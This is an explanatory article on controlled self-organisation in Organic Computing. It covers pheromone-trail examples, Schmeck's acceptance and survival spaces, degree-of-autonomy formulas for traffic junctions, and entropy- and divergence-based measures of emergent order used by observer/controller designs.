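# Controlled self-organisation: keeping human control over autonomous systems with emergent behaviour

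## Self-organisation, emergence and the demand for human control

Controlled self-organisation is a way of engineering systems made up of many interacting units, such as robots, cameras, traffic signals or software agents. The units coordinate among themselves without a central plan. People outside the system set its goals and can step in when the resulting order is harmful. Much of the theory comes from Organic Computing, a research programme that began in Germany in 2002. It aimed to give technical systems some of the resilience of living ones while leaving people in charge.

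### How ants settle on a path

Foraging ants are the usual example of self-organisation. An Argentine ant that has found food marks the way to the nest with pheromone, a scent that other ants follow. Those ants add their own pheromone, which makes the trail more attractive. The scent also evaporates, so a trail lasts only while ants keep using it. The colony tends to end up on a short route even though no ant compares routes.

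Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues (1997) explain why with an experiment in which a bridge with two branches links the nest to the food. When the branches are equally long, the first ants choose at random. Once a few more ants have taken one branch, their scent draws others and the lead grows. When one branch is shorter, the first ants to get back to the nest are those that took it in both directions. The short branch is therefore marked with scent twice before the long one is, so the next ants to leave the nest tend to choose it.

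*Local rules* are the instructions each unit follows, using only information from its surroundings. For the ants, these are to follow scent and to leave scent. *Self-organisation* is order or function that arises from local interaction among a system's parts without a central plan. *Emergence* is behaviour of the whole system that nobody programmed into any single part, like the colony's preference for the short branch.

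Researchers do not all use the words this way. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby coined the modern term "self-organizing system" in 1947, but Gershenson, Trianni and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* that there may still be no single agreed definition. Richter's Karlsruhe doctoral thesis, *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems* (2009), adds that self-organisation and emergence may each occur without the other and that the relation between them is unsettled. The core idea is still stable enough to work with, and it applies well beyond insects. In a well-known computer model of flocking, each simulated bird stays near its neighbours, matches their direction and avoids collisions. Those three rules produce a convincing flock with no leader.

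Bonabeau and colleagues list four ingredients that this kind of self-organisation needs. Positive feedback amplifies small differences, as when scent recruits ants that lay more scent. Negative feedback limits this growth, because there are only so many foragers, the food runs out or the trail gets crowded. Chance matters too, because an ant that loses its way may discover something better. Finally, there must be enough interactions for these effects to build up.

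Nothing in that list guarantees a good result. Bonabeau and colleagues report that if experimenters open the short branch only after Argentine ants have established a trail on the long one, the ants stay on the long branch because its scent is already too strong for a new trail to compete with. This is the same feedback that can lead a colony to the short branch. The ant *Lasius niger* can still switch to the short branch, but only because it does not rely on the trail alone. Midway along the long branch, it often detects that it is heading almost at right angles to its intended direction and turns back.

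Later work suggested that ants are less bound to their trails than they had seemed. Reid, Sumpter and Beekman (2011), in *Optimisation in a natural system*, turned the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into a maze with 32,768 possible routes between nest and food, gave Argentine ants an hour to solve it, and then blocked the connection they used most. Shtull-Trauring (2010), covering the study for the newspaper *Haaretz*, reported that 83% of colonies found the shortest route within the hour. After the blockage, nearly 86% of the remaining colonies settled on the best route still open. Colonies that had explored the maze before it contained food adapted better. But the blockage had made the old trail unusable, and replacing such a trail is different from abandoning a mediocre one that still works and attracts ants, like the one on the bridge.

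Engineered systems can also fall into useless order. Richter gives the example of lifts in a building that gradually synchronise until they travel up and down together. This is order by any ordinary measure, and nobody programmed it, but a passenger who has just missed one lift must wait for all of them to come back.

Whether such order counts as organisation depends on what somebody wants from the system. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen use an example from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer. Ice cream left out of the freezer reaches equilibrium with the room, which makes it more ordered from one physical point of view but ruins it for the eater. They argue that an observer sets the purpose, which is never a property of the system itself. For a technical system, that observer is the user or the developer, and the local rules do not show whether either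 of them is satisfied.

### Why engineers want it

The main argument for self-organisation is that designers cannot foresee every situation. A conventional design fixes the response to each case in advance, which works as long as someone can list the cases. Nobody can do this for networks of devices that join, leave, fail and affect one another. *08141 Abstracts Collection* (Bellman, Hinchey and colleagues, 2008) presents this problem as the starting point of a 2008 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, and states that people will be unable to design every component in detail or anticipate every configuration. Richter makes the same argument about cars, citing an estimate that electric and electronic components already caused about half of all breakdowns.

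Local control can also respond faster than central control. Richter notes that units that respond locally can start adapting at once, whereas a central computer that could in theory work out the best response to any disturbance may not finish before the surroundings change again.

The other attraction is that when no single unit holds the plan, the failure of one need not stop the system. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Jörg Hähner presented networked cameras that divide an area among themselves. Each camera communicates with its neighbours and calculates where to point, so when one fails, the others rearrange their views. Hähner's evidence came from simulations with hundreds of cameras. Erik Maehle described first experiments in which a six-legged walking robot named OSCAR adapted its gait to damaged or missing legs.

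Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, claim that self-organising systems return to a range of acceptable performance faster than conventional ones after a disturbance. They call it a misconception that such systems generally perform better, and they value self-organisation only as a means to this robustness. Richter cautions that robustness in nature often belongs to the swarm rather than its members, and that many natural systems are not robust at all. An ant colony can do well while many ants die, so it is a poor model for a system whose individual units carry passengers.

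### Why they also fear it

The behaviour of a whole system can be hard to predict from its local rules. *Macrotermes* termites, for example, build with soil pellets that carry an attractive pheromone. When only a few termites are at work, the pheromone fades between visits and the pellets stay scattered. Above a critical number of workers, the deposits attract more deposits and pillars form. Bonabeau and colleagues stress that individual termites follow the same rules in both cases and only the size of the group differs. An engineer who had tested these rules only on a small group would have seen no sign of the pillars.

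Working backwards from the wanted behaviour to the local rules is no easier. Designers who want a colony of artificial ants to find short routes cannot tell from that goal alone how quickly the pheromone should evaporate. If it lasts too long, old trails block better ones, and if it evaporates too fast, no trail forms. The right rate also depends on the size of the colony, because a pheromone that evaporates faster needs more ants to keep a trail stable.

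Richter describes this as a conflict between two design methods. Top-down design, the classical method, begins with a specification of what the whole system should do and refines it step by step into a model detailed enough to generate code or run a machine. It assumes that the developer can in principle predict all the system's states, and that requirements on the whole can be divided among the parts. Bottom-up design begins with what each part can do and lets the behaviour of the whole arise from their interaction. The developer does not need to predict every state, but has no assurance about the outcome. Even with ants, nobody can predict exactly where the trails will run.

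Neither method is enough by itself, so engineers have to combine them and decide how much freedom to leave the parts. Developers will not give up setting goals, and, as Richter remarks, a heap of screws, metal parts and electronics is unlikely to assemble itself into a car. But a system whose parts have too little freedom cannot adapt to anything its designers did not foresee, while too much freedom, Richter warns, could result in uncontrollable chaos. The choice is harder when the units learn, because they often learn from mistakes and must be allowed to make some, even though a mistake in a safety-critical application may be disastrous.

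### Organic Computing and autonomic computing

Organic Computing grew out of this double problem. In November 2002 a group within the German computer science society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, held a workshop to predict how computer engineering would develop over the next five to ten years. Twenty people from universities and industry wrote up the results in a position paper, published in 2003 jointly with the German society for information technology. That paper, VDE/ITG/GI's *Organic Computing*, argued that growing complexity would require a pattern of use and cooperation oriented more to human beings than to technology. Schmeck (2008), in a talk looking back on it, listed among its principles that complex networked systems must remain "manageable and controllable" and that future computers must be trustworthy.

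The German Research Foundation funded a priority programme on the subject from 2005 to 2011. The plan had three two-year phases, the first on understanding and quantifying self-organisation, the second on methods for building self-organising systems, and the third on technical applications. By 2009 the programme supported 18 projects with about €2 million a year, on topics from traffic control to chip design. Tomforde and colleagues define an organic system as a technical system with sensors and actuators that adapts by itself to the conditions it perceives and keeps improving its own usefulness. Their motto for the approach is "Move design-time decisions into runtime!" This matters for human control because the running system takes over decisions that an engineer used to make at a desk, with time to check them.

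IBM had begun a similar effort slightly earlier, in 2001, when it warned that software was becoming too complex for people to manage and proposed *autonomic computing*, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes computing systems that configure, optimise, repair and protect themselves. In one example, an accounting system installs five new software modules. Automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately returns to the old version. A diagnostic component then identifies the faulty module and sends a report to a software developer, who fixes it.

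Autonomic computing and Organic Computing share most of their vocabulary and many of their techniques, but they differ on the role of humans. Huebscher and McCann write in their survey that autonomic computing aimed at "decreasing human involvement". Kephart and Chess expected the software at first only to collect information for administrators, later to advise them, and eventually to make and carry out lower-level decisions itself. According to Richter, autonomic computing was about running servers without active interaction between people and machines, while Organic Computing dealt with large collections of devices that serve people directly, and treated that interaction as essential.

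IBM's autonomic computing was meant to remove the need for a person to watch the system and adjust it from moment to moment in daily operation, but people would keep other roles. Administrators would still set the high-level objectives, and in the accounting example a human developer still repairs the faulty module. Organic Computing also automated much of the monitoring and adjustment, but its proponents required that people be able to intervene.

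### A "somewhat contradictory" demand

Tomforde and colleagues write that organic systems should adjust to human needs in a trustworthy way and "should allow for explicit interference ...". They call the resulting requirement, controlled self-organisation, "somewhat contradictory". Richter had already conceded that the phrase "might be a contradiction by itself".

There is a real tension between self-organisation and control. A system is self-organising to the extent that its order comes from interactions among its parts rather than from a command, while control means that someone outside the system can decide what that order will be. Gershenson and Heylighen write that the purpose of an artificial self-organising system "should not be explicitly designed, programmed, or controlled" but should emerge as the parts adapt to one another. Organic Computing starts from the opposite premise, that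 a technical system must serve the goals its users give it.

The reasons for wanting self-organisation also count against interference. Engineers turned to it because nobody could foresee what a complex system would need to do. A person who interferes has to predict how the whole system will respond when some of its parts change, and designers found they could not make that prediction. If the system comes to depend on one overseer, human or automatic, to keep it within bounds, a failure of that overseer also matters a great deal. Yet without interference, nothing stops the ants from keeping to the long branch or the lifts from travelling in a pack.

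Researchers have responded mainly by treating autonomy as a matter of degree and by adding components that observe the system and intervene in it. Some designs have no obvious place for such components. At Dagstuhl in 2008, Peter Dittrich of the University of Jena asked whether emergence could itself be used to control complex computer systems, and if so, "where is the controller?" He had in mind architectures in which no part can be identified as the controller. These also raised the question of how people would tell the controller what they wanted.

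## Permitted states and degrees of autonomy

In the 2008 talk, Schmeck described the traditional view that a system is "either self-organised or controlled, but not both". If this is right, nobody can build a system that is both, which is the goal of Organic Computing. Whether it is right depends on which kinds of outside influence count as control.

### What the strict definition rules out

*Self-organization in multi-agent systems* (Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos, 2005) defines self-organisation as the process by which a running system changes its organisation "without explicit external command". The definition came from a European group working on multi-agent systems, which consist of many interacting software agents. The paper distinguishes two grades. A *strongly self-organising* system has no explicit central control, internal or external, while a *weakly self-organising*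 system may reorganise under its own central control or plan. The paper's example of the weak grade is a termite colony, in which the queen provides central control from within. She gives off a pheromone that thins out with distance, so the workers build their arches equally far from her.

On this view, a traffic network that reorganises on orders from someone in a control room is not self-organising in either sense. If a computer within the network coordinates all the junctions, the network is weakly self-organising at best.

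The definition forbids commands about the system's organisation but allows other influences. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues say that a self-organising system adapts to changes in its goals as well as in its environment, and in a technical system someone outside usually changes the goals. They also describe Bénard cells, hexagonal cells of circulating liquid that form when someone heats a layer of fluid from below to a certain point. With more heat, the cells disappear. The person controlling the heat decides whether there will be a pattern, but does not put the cells in place.

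The alternative is to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Tomforde and colleagues take the "self" in self-organisation to mean that outside control is absent, limited or confined to setting goals. They want a system to have enough autonomy to make local decisions, but not full autonomy, because its user could then no longer control it. Gershenson, in *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems*, similarly holds that all engineered self-organising systems are autonomous to some degree, since their designers do not determine everything they do. But this is autonomy from the designer, which differs from autonomy from the user. A robot swarm could behave in ways its designer did not expect and still stop when told to, or it could behave exactly as designed and not respond to anyone's commands.

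Richter assumes that the units can run without an observer or controller, though less well. The observer measures the units and summarises their state, and the controller compares that summary with the goals and chooses how to intervene. If the units keep some order without either, that order cannot have come from the controller, even if the controller sometimes changes it. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that controlled self-organisation is a contradiction, but only for systems that keep working unsupervised.

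Organic Computing researchers have described the relation between self-organisation and controllability differently. Schmeck called them "orthogonal requirements", which implies that more of one need not mean less of the other. Würtz (2010), introducing a journal issue that included a fuller paper by Schmeck and colleagues, called them "conflicting objectives". Deciding between these descriptions requires specifying which states of a system are permitted and how much of the control over it comes from outside.

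### Target, acceptance and survival

Schmeck describes a system at any moment by its *state*, a list of values. For a road junction, these include how many cars arrive, how fast they travel, the gaps between them and the current settings of the lights. The user supplies evaluation criteria, which turn each state into one or more numbers, such as the average delay or the number of stops. These criteria divide the possible states into nested sets:

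- The *target space* contains the states that meet the criteria perfectly, which by convention means a score of zero.
- The *acceptance space* contains every state the user regards as good enough. The user sets a threshold, and any state that scores within it belongs to this set.
- The *survival space* contains every state from which control actions can bring the system back into the acceptance space.
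- The remaining states form a "dead zone", where the system is beyond repair.

The boundaries depend partly on human choices. A user who accepts a delay of 60 seconds instead of 40 enlarges the acceptance space without any change to the traffic lights. The survival space also depends on the available controls, so an engineer who removes an override may make a repairable state unrepairable.

A *disturbance* moves the system from one state to another. Schmeck's definitions always refer to a particular set of disturbances, and the condition must hold for every disturbance in that set:

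- A system is *weakly robust* if an acceptable state always stays acceptable. It is *strongly robust* if, in addition, a target state always remains a target state.
- A system is *adaptable* if a disturbance may push it out of the acceptance space but never out of the survival space, and outside control can bring it back.
- A system is *adaptive* if it is adaptable and also returns without outside control.

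Schmeck uses a separate term, *flexibility*, for coping with a change in the user's objectives. Such a change moves the target or acceptance space, while the system's state stays the same.

An adaptive system must therefore also be adaptable. A machine that always recovered by itself but ignored every outside command would not count as adaptive. Schmeck's definition requires that human control be possible, so it is stricter than the ordinary meaning of "adaptive".

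*Organic Traffic Control* (Prothmann, 2011) gives an example of a disturbance in a real road network. On 27 June 2010, traffic on the Südtangente, a main road in Karlsruhe, fell drastically while Germany played England at the football World Cup, and was slightly heavier than usual for the rest of the day. A timetable of signal plans can handle the weekday rush hours but not every such event, so Prothmann wanted junctions that choose and improve their own signal plans during operation.

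Suppose that drivers at one junction usually wait 25 seconds, that the user accepts up to 40, and that an accident on a parallel road sends extra cars through. If the delay rises to 35 seconds, the state stays in the acceptance space, as weak robustness requires. If it rises to 70, the state leaves that space. The junction may then lengthen the green phase for the crowded approach and bring the delay down to 38 seconds by itself, as an adaptive system would. If the delay stays at 70 until an operator changes the signal plan, this shows only that the junction is adaptable. In the worst case, the queues reach back through the neighbouring junctions until the cars block one another and no change of lights can move them. That state is in the dead zone as long as the lights are the only controls. If police officers could also direct cars out of the jam, the same state might belong to the survival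 space.

A junction is adaptive only if it can recover from every disturbance in a defined set, so one good recovery is not enough to show that it is. The set is hard to define, because engineers turned to self-organisation when nobody could list the disturbances in advance. A claim that a system is robust or adaptive therefore applies only to the disturbances that were listed.

The definitions also set no time limit, so a junction that recovers in five hours is as adaptive as one that recovers in five minutes. Tomforde and colleagues, however, count a quick return to acceptable performance as part of robustness. Schmeck would often use "adaptive" for what they call "robust".

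### Measuring the degree of autonomy

The sets of states describe how well a system is doing but not who controls it. To measure that, Schmeck counts *configurations*, the combinations of settings that control actions can select. The *internal variability*, Vᵢ, is the logarithm of the number of configurations of the units themselves, which make up the supervised system. The *external variability*, Vₑ, is the logarithm of the number of configurations that the user can select from outside once the units have an observer and a controller. With base-2 logarithms, both are measured in bits, and one bit corresponds to a choice between two equally open options.

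The difference between the two is the *complexity reduction*, R, and its share of the internal variability is the static *degree of autonomy*, α:

R = Vᵢ − Vₑ

α = R / Vᵢ = (Vᵢ − Vₑ) / Vᵢ

Take a network of ten junctions with eight possible settings each. It has 8¹⁰ configurations, a little over a billion. Since 8¹⁰ equals 2³⁰, the internal variability is 30 bits. If the user can only choose among four objectives, such as short delays or few stops, the external variability is 2 bits. The complexity reduction is then 28 bits and the degree of autonomy is 28/30, or about 0.93. Other controls give other values:

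| What the user can do | Options open to the user | Vₑ in bits | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Choose one of four objectives | 4 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Choose one of four objectives or stop all traffic | 5 | 2.3 | 0.92 |
| Choose an objective and also set each junction by hand | about 4.3 billion | 32 | −0.07 |

At α = 1 the system is fully autonomous, which Schmeck calls undesirable because nobody outside can control it. The value in the last row is negative because Schmeck allows the user to act on the units' own settings as well as on the objectives, which gives the user more options than the units have configurations.

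That row also exposes a weakness of the static measure, which treats a control as equally important whether people use it every minute or once in ten years. Schmeck therefore adds a *dynamic* degree of autonomy, β, which counts the control actions that actually take place. Let vᵢ(t) be the number of bits of internal action at time t, and vₑ(t) the number of bits of external action. Over a period from t₁ to t₂:

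β = ∫(vᵢ(t) − vₑ(t)) dt / ∫vᵢ(t) dt

Suppose the controllers in the ten-junction network choose new settings every minute, at 30 bits a time. An operator takes over for five minutes of one hour and sets every junction by hand. The controllers contribute 55 × 30 = 1,650 bits in that hour and the operator contributes 5 × 30 = 150, so β is 1,500/1,650, or about 0.91. Averaged over the whole day, with no further intervention, β rises above 0.99. The daily figure barely reflects the intervention, even though it may have prevented a disaster.

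Schmeck defines a self-organising system as allowing for controlled self-organisation if it has a small static and a high dynamic degree of self-organisation. The talk gives static and dynamic formulas only for autonomy, so the definition most naturally means that the user could take over a great deal but seldom does. The network with manual override meets this condition, with a static degree of −0.07 and a dynamic degree of 0.91 in the hour of the intervention. The network with four objectives does not, because its static degree is 0.93.

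This is the best case for calling the two requirements orthogonal, since a system can allow a great deal of intervention while needing little of it in practice. The requirements still conflict when someone does intervene, because junctions are not organising themselves, by any definition, while an operator sets their lights by hand. Schmeck lists finding the right balance between phases of self-organisation and phases of control among the open problems.

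Schmeck's measure of self-organisation is simpler. If an adaptive system has *m* highly autonomous elements and *k* control mechanisms, its degree of self-organisation is the ratio *k* : *m*. The system is strongly self-organised if it has at least as many control mechanisms as elements, and weakly self-organised if it has only one control mechanism. Ten junctions that each have their own controller have a ratio of 10 : 10, so they are strongly self-organised.

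The terms "strongly" and "weakly" self-organised come from Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues, but Schmeck uses them differently. Prothmann also developed a hierarchical version of the traffic system, in which a Regional Manager coordinates the junctions. Adding such a manager to the ten junctions changes the ratio to 11 : 10. Schmeck's measure counts controllers but ignores whether one directs the others, so the network is still strongly self-organised by that measure. Under the stricter original definition, it is at most weakly self-organising because it now has a central control.

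### The cost of having few controls

A short list of objectives is easier to use than a billion combinations of settings, but it has a drawback that follows from the cyberneticist Ashby's *law of requisite variety*. Variety here means the number of different possibilities. Under this law, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces.

The argument is short. Suppose that a system faces D different disturbances and its regulator has R different responses (here R is a number of responses and no longer the complexity reduction). Suppose also that two different disturbances, met with the same response, always lead to different outcomes. With only R responses to go round, at least one of them has to serve D/R disturbances or more. Each of those disturbances leads to its own outcome, so there must be at least D/R different outcomes. In logarithms:

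variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

If a junction faces eight traffic situations and its regulator has only four responses, the regulator can at best limit the results to two outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, some situations will end badly whatever the regulator chooses. Eight responses could be enough if the regulator picks the right one each time.

In the ten-junction network, specifying a configuration takes 30 bits, but a user choosing among four objectives supplies only 2. Each objective leaves about 268 million configurations open on average, and the junctions' controllers make the remaining 28-bit choice. The complexity reduction, also 28 bits, therefore measures both how much choice the user is spared and how much is left to the controllers. The user loses precision as a result, and cannot hold one junction at red for an ambulance while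 leaving the other nine alone unless one of the four objectives happens to have that effect.

The controllers probably need fewer than 28 bits. Many of the billion configurations will have much the same effect on traffic, and the law relates the number of responses to the number of disturbances, not to the number of configurations. If only 16 situations that call for different treatment ever arise in the network, 4 bits of response could be enough. The user's 2 bits would still be too few, and the controllers would have to supply the rest.

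The law also applies to manual override. Override nominally gives the operator all 30 bits, but the operator must find out what is happening at ten junctions, decide what to do and act before the traffic changes again. The operator's effective variety is the number of different responses they can produce in time. A low static degree of autonomy can therefore overstate how much control people have.

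### What the degree of autonomy leaves out

The most serious gap in the formula is that it cannot distinguish a network that people can stop in an emergency from one they cannot. It counts options and gives each the same weight. In the table above, giving the user a way to stop all traffic lowers the degree of autonomy from 0.93 to 0.92, but adding an unimportant fifth objective, such as favouring cars of a certain colour, would lower it by the same amount. Someone worried about harmful emergent behaviour may care more about being able to stop the network than about the other 29 bits.

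The formula also doesn't measure whether the options work. If all four objectives produced the same traffic pattern, the user would have no influence, but α would still be 0.93. Schmeck listed "Does 'control by objectives' work?" among the open questions. A better measure would count the different results that a user can reliably bring about, and finding those would require experiments.

The value of α also depends on how finely engineers describe the system. If they record 64 settings per junction instead of 8, the internal variability doubles to 60 bits and α rises to 0.97, even if the extra settings make no difference to traffic. A later paper, *To Adapt or Not to Adapt*, proposes a statistical measure of self-adaptation and acknowledges that its values depend heavily on the number, type and resolution of the parameters used to calculate them. The measure can rank cases, but its absolute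 value cannot be read as a degree of self-adaptation. The same caution seems right for α, which is more useful for comparing two sets of controls on one network than for comparing a traffic network with a robot swarm.

Adding another ten junctions with eight settings each would also raise α to 0.97, but here the increase is meaningful because the user would have to govern twice as many junctions with the same four objectives.

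A deeper difficulty is that inside and outside control cannot always be separated. The formula subtracts one from the other as if each bit came from only one source. *Autonomy*, which tests its own information-theoretic measure on simple automata and a moving agent, identifies effects that arise only from the combination of system and environment, so that neither alone is their cause. In traffic control, for example, an operator might ask for priority for buses, a junction might detect a bus at the end of a long queue, and the lights might then stay green for two minutes. Both the operator's request and the junction's measurement were needed for this to happen. If a pedestrian is hurt as a result, counting bits will not settle who was in control.

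Finally, neither α nor β refers to the acceptance space. A network with any degree of autonomy can be running smoothly or standing still, so even a system that divides control sensibly needs some way of staying within permitted states. Designers can try to choose local rules that make good states likely from the start, which is called guided self-organisation. They can also impose limits while the system runs. Hoffmann, Nafz and colleagues do this for industrial robots in *Developing Self-Organizing Robotic Cells using Organic Computing Principles*. The robots may organise themselves freely within a set of constraints, and must restore any constraint that a failure breaks.

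## Measuring emergent order while the system runs

A constraint on a self-organising system does little good unless something detects in time that the system is about to break it. In Organic Computing, the observer therefore has to detect a pattern, such as a jam in a robot swarm, while it is forming. An engineer who finds the jam in a recording the next day is too late to prevent the damage. The observer must also reduce its findings to a few numbers, because the controller has to compare the present state with a goal or threshold and cannot do that with hundreds of separate positions and speeds.

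Richter wants a measure of emergence to meet four requirements. It must be available immediately, since the controller acts on the current situation. It must stay within a fixed range, usually from 0 to 1, and it must not change merely because the system has gained or lost units. A higher value must also mean more emergence, but the values only give a ranking, so 0.4 indicates more emergence than 0.2 but not necessarily twice as much.

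### The observer's steps

The observer repeats the same steps for as long as the system runs. In a warehouse where robots carry parcels, for example, a *monitor* samples raw data, such as each robot's coordinates and the number of parcels delivered, and stores them in a log. A *pre-processor* selects the relevant data and calculates quantities that the sensors do not supply, such as speed from two successive positions. A *data analyser* turns the data on individual robots into values for the whole system, such as how clustered the robots are. A *predictor* estimates future values from the log. An *aggregator* then smooths out noise and passes the controller a short summary of current and earlier values. *Measurement and Control of Self-organised Behaviour in Robot Swarms* (Mnif, Richter and colleagues, 2007) adapted this design to a robot swarm to prevent unwanted collective behaviour.

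Observing everything is rarely practical. Richter points out that a large system may have too few sensors, and that collecting and processing all the data may take too much bandwidth, computing power or energy. The controller can therefore change which attributes the observer samples, how often and in which part of the system. If a jam seems likely in one aisle of the warehouse, the observer can collect detailed data there and only rough data elsewhere. However, it may then miss a harmful pattern that forms in an aisle or attribute it hardly samples.

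### Order as missing entropy

For the analysis step, Richter uses a measure from Mnif and Müller-Schloer, described in their chapter *Quantitative Emergence* (2011). The measure uses *entropy*, which in Claude Shannon's information theory is the average amount of information needed to describe something. An ordered system needs a shorter description than a disordered one, so low entropy indicates order.

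To calculate it, the observer takes one attribute that has a limited number of possible values, N. It counts how many units have each value and divides by the total number of units. The result is a proportion pⱼ for each value j. The entropy of the attribute is then:

H = Σ pⱼ · log₂(1/pⱼ)

The term log₂(1/pⱼ) is the information, in bits, gained by learning that a unit has value j. If half the units have that value, the gain is 1 bit, and if one in eight has it, 3 bits. H is the average gain over all units. It is zero when every unit has the same value and reaches its maximum, Hmax = log₂ N, when all N values are equally common.

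Emergence is the gap between the maximum and the current entropy. Dividing the gap by the maximum gives *relative emergence*:

e = (Hmax − H) / Hmax

A value of 0 means maximum disorder, and a value of 1 means that all units are alike in this attribute.

Richter illustrates the calculation with nine balls in two colours. If five balls have one colour and four the other:

H = 5/9 · log₂(9/5) + 4/9 · log₂(9/4) = 0.471 + 0.520 = 0.991 bits

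If eight balls have one colour and only one has the other:

H = 8/9 · log₂(9/8) + 1/9 · log₂(9) = 0.151 + 0.352 = 0.503 bits

With two colours, Hmax is 1 bit, so relative emergence is 0.009 in the first case and 0.497 in the second. The second value may seem low, given that all but one of the balls match, and a controller with a threshold of 0.5 would not react to it. This is a good reason to treat the values as a ranking and choose thresholds by experiment.

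Mnif and Müller-Schloer's definition of emergence also requires that the order arise without outside intervention. The formula cannot show whether it did, because e rises in the same way if somebody sorts the balls by hand. To measure self-organised order, an observer therefore also needs a record of what people and the controller have done to the system.

### Fingerprints and early warning

A single attribute is rarely enough to measure a system's order. Nine balls can lie in neat rows while their colours are thoroughly mixed, so they are orderly in position but disorderly in colour. The observer therefore calculates e separately for several attributes, and Richter calls the list of results the system's *fingerprint*. One of Richter's illustrations plots six attributes, including the two coordinates, direction and colour, on separate axes of a radar chart, and the shape on the chart changes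 as the system changes.

A fingerprint can separate patterns that look alike in one attribute. Warehouse robots driving along an aisle in convoy have a high value for direction. Robots jammed in a doorway and turning in all directions to get out have high values for both coordinates but a low value for direction. The attributes in the fingerprint depend on the sensors, however. Richter notes that a camera above the simulated animals in the thesis could record their positions but not their energy levels.

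The predictor can warn of a cluster before it forms. In a method Richter describes, the observer records each unit's position twice, Δt apart. If the unit has moved a distance l, its speed is v = l/Δt, and if it keeps the same speed and direction, it will travel a further d = v · τ in time τ. A robot that moved 2 metres in the last second would be 10 metres further along its line in five seconds. If the projected paths of many robots end close together, a cluster will probably form, even if the robots are still evenly spread and e is still low.

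Richter suggests comparing any predictor with two very simple ones. The first predicts that a value will stay the same, and the second that it will change by as much as it did last time. Extending paths in straight lines applies the second predictor to each unit's position. This should work well for robots crossing an open floor but badly for robots that keep turning, and the errors grow as τ gets longer. Richter's own experiments did not use prediction.

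### Where the entropy measure fails

The result depends on how finely the observer divides an attribute. Suppose a floor has eight columns and all the robots have gathered in the two middle ones, half in each. With eight columns, H is 1 bit and Hmax is 3 bits, so e is 0.67, which indicates strong order. If the observer records only whether a robot is in the left or the right half of the floor, H is still 1 bit but Hmax is also 1 bit, so e is 0, which indicates complete disorder. Gershenson and Heylighen argue more generally that the same system can appear to organise or disorganise itself depending on the level of description.

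The number of units also affects the measured value, although Richter required that it should not. Forty robots placed at random on a floor with 30 columns will crowd some columns and leave others empty by chance. On average, this gives a relative emergence of about 0.12 for the column. With 400 robots, the average falls to about 0.01. An engineer therefore has to find out which values are normal for a particular system before setting a threshold. For example, in Richter's simulated flock, relative emergence for one coordinate was around 0.25 when the animals had dispersed and 0.6 or higher when they had clustered.

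Different spatial patterns can also have the same value. Richter considers five agents on a three-by-three grid. If they form a cross, the columns contain one, three and one agents, and so do the rows, which gives an e of about 0.14 for each coordinate. An L shape along two walls gives the same values, because the formula uses only the number of agents in each row or column, not the position of that row or column in the grid. For the same reason, robots split evenly between two neighbouring columns have the same column entropy as robots split evenly between columns at opposite walls. The observer also treats the coordinates separately, so three agents on a diagonal count as completely disordered, because each row and each column contains one agent.

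Richter concedes that the measure alone cannot, in theory, distinguish critical from uncritical situations, but found it acceptable in practice because agents that attract one another hardly ever form the misleading patterns. As an alternative, Richter divided a 30-by-30 grid into nine equal squares and had the observer report the most crowded one. This shows the controller where the cluster is, but it can detect only crowding, and a boundary between squares may split a cluster.

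None of these refinements shows whether order is good or bad. When lifts bunch together, the system becomes more ordered, but passengers wait longer on average. A *green wave*, in which successive traffic lights are timed to let drivers through without stopping, is also highly ordered, but breaking it up would make traffic worse.

In his requirements, Richter equates a value of 0 with perfect behaviour and a value near 1 with poor behaviour. This holds only where order is unwanted. The controller needs a separate measure of results, such as waiting time, to determine whether the system has left its acceptance space.

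### Comparing the present with a reference

A *divergence* is a number that expresses how much two probability distributions differ. Fisch, Jänicke and colleagues (2010), in a paper also called *Quantitative Emergence*, proposed divergences as a refinement of the entropy approach. One widely used example is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions p and q, it is:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pⱼ · log₂(pⱼ/qⱼ)

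The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If p is the current distribution and q gives every value the same probability, the divergence reduces to Hmax − H, which is the original measure before division by Hmax. The entropy approach is therefore a special case in which the reference is maximum disorder. With a divergence, an engineer can choose a more useful reference, such as the system's normal behaviour.

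Divergence can detect changes that relative emergence misses. If eight red balls and one green ball become eight green balls and one red, relative emergence stays at 0.497, while the divergence between the two states is 2.33 bits. However, divergence does not show whether order has increased. It also depends on which state comes first, so engineers can average KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) to remove the effect of direction. That average is about 0.45 bits whether the colours change from a five-four split to an eight-one split or back again.

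*Measuring Self-organisation at Runtime* (Tomforde, Kantert and Sick, 2017) uses this averaged divergence to measure the amount of self-organisation, which it treats as separate from emergence. It assumes that units must exchange messages to change their relations with one another. The observer records each message's sender, receiver, size and time, and compares the pattern in the current time window with that in an earlier one. The observer doesn't need access to the contents of the messages or the inner workings of the units, which is useful when the units belong to different owners.

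Tomforde and colleagues give the example of a network of junctions that arrange green waves among themselves. While an arrangement holds, the junctions send only routine messages to check that their neighbours are still there. When the main flow of commuters reverses at midday, the junctions have to find new partners and agree on new timings, so the message pattern changes and the divergence should rise. They reasoned this through but did not simulate it.

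They also acknowledge several weaknesses. The divergence has no upper limit, so it lacks the fixed range that Richter asked for. Slow changes are hard to detect if the reference is the window just before the current one, and oscillations are hard to detect if it is a fixed window from the start of the run. If units reorganised by all broadcasting to one another at regular intervals, they would produce almost the same pattern each time, and the measure would give no meaningful result. Even when the measure works, a rise shows only that the units are communicating differently. They may be recovering from a fault or organising themselves into a worse state.

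### What the whole predicts beyond its parts

Some collective patterns don't change the proportions that entropy and divergence measures compare, so these measures miss them. For example, a row of switches might flip at random, except that nine times out of ten the number of "on" switches stays even or stays odd. About half the switches are on at any moment, so relative emergence is close to 0. Watching any single switch doesn't help predict what comes next, but someone who counts all the "on" switches can predict with 90% accuracy whether the next count will be even or odd.

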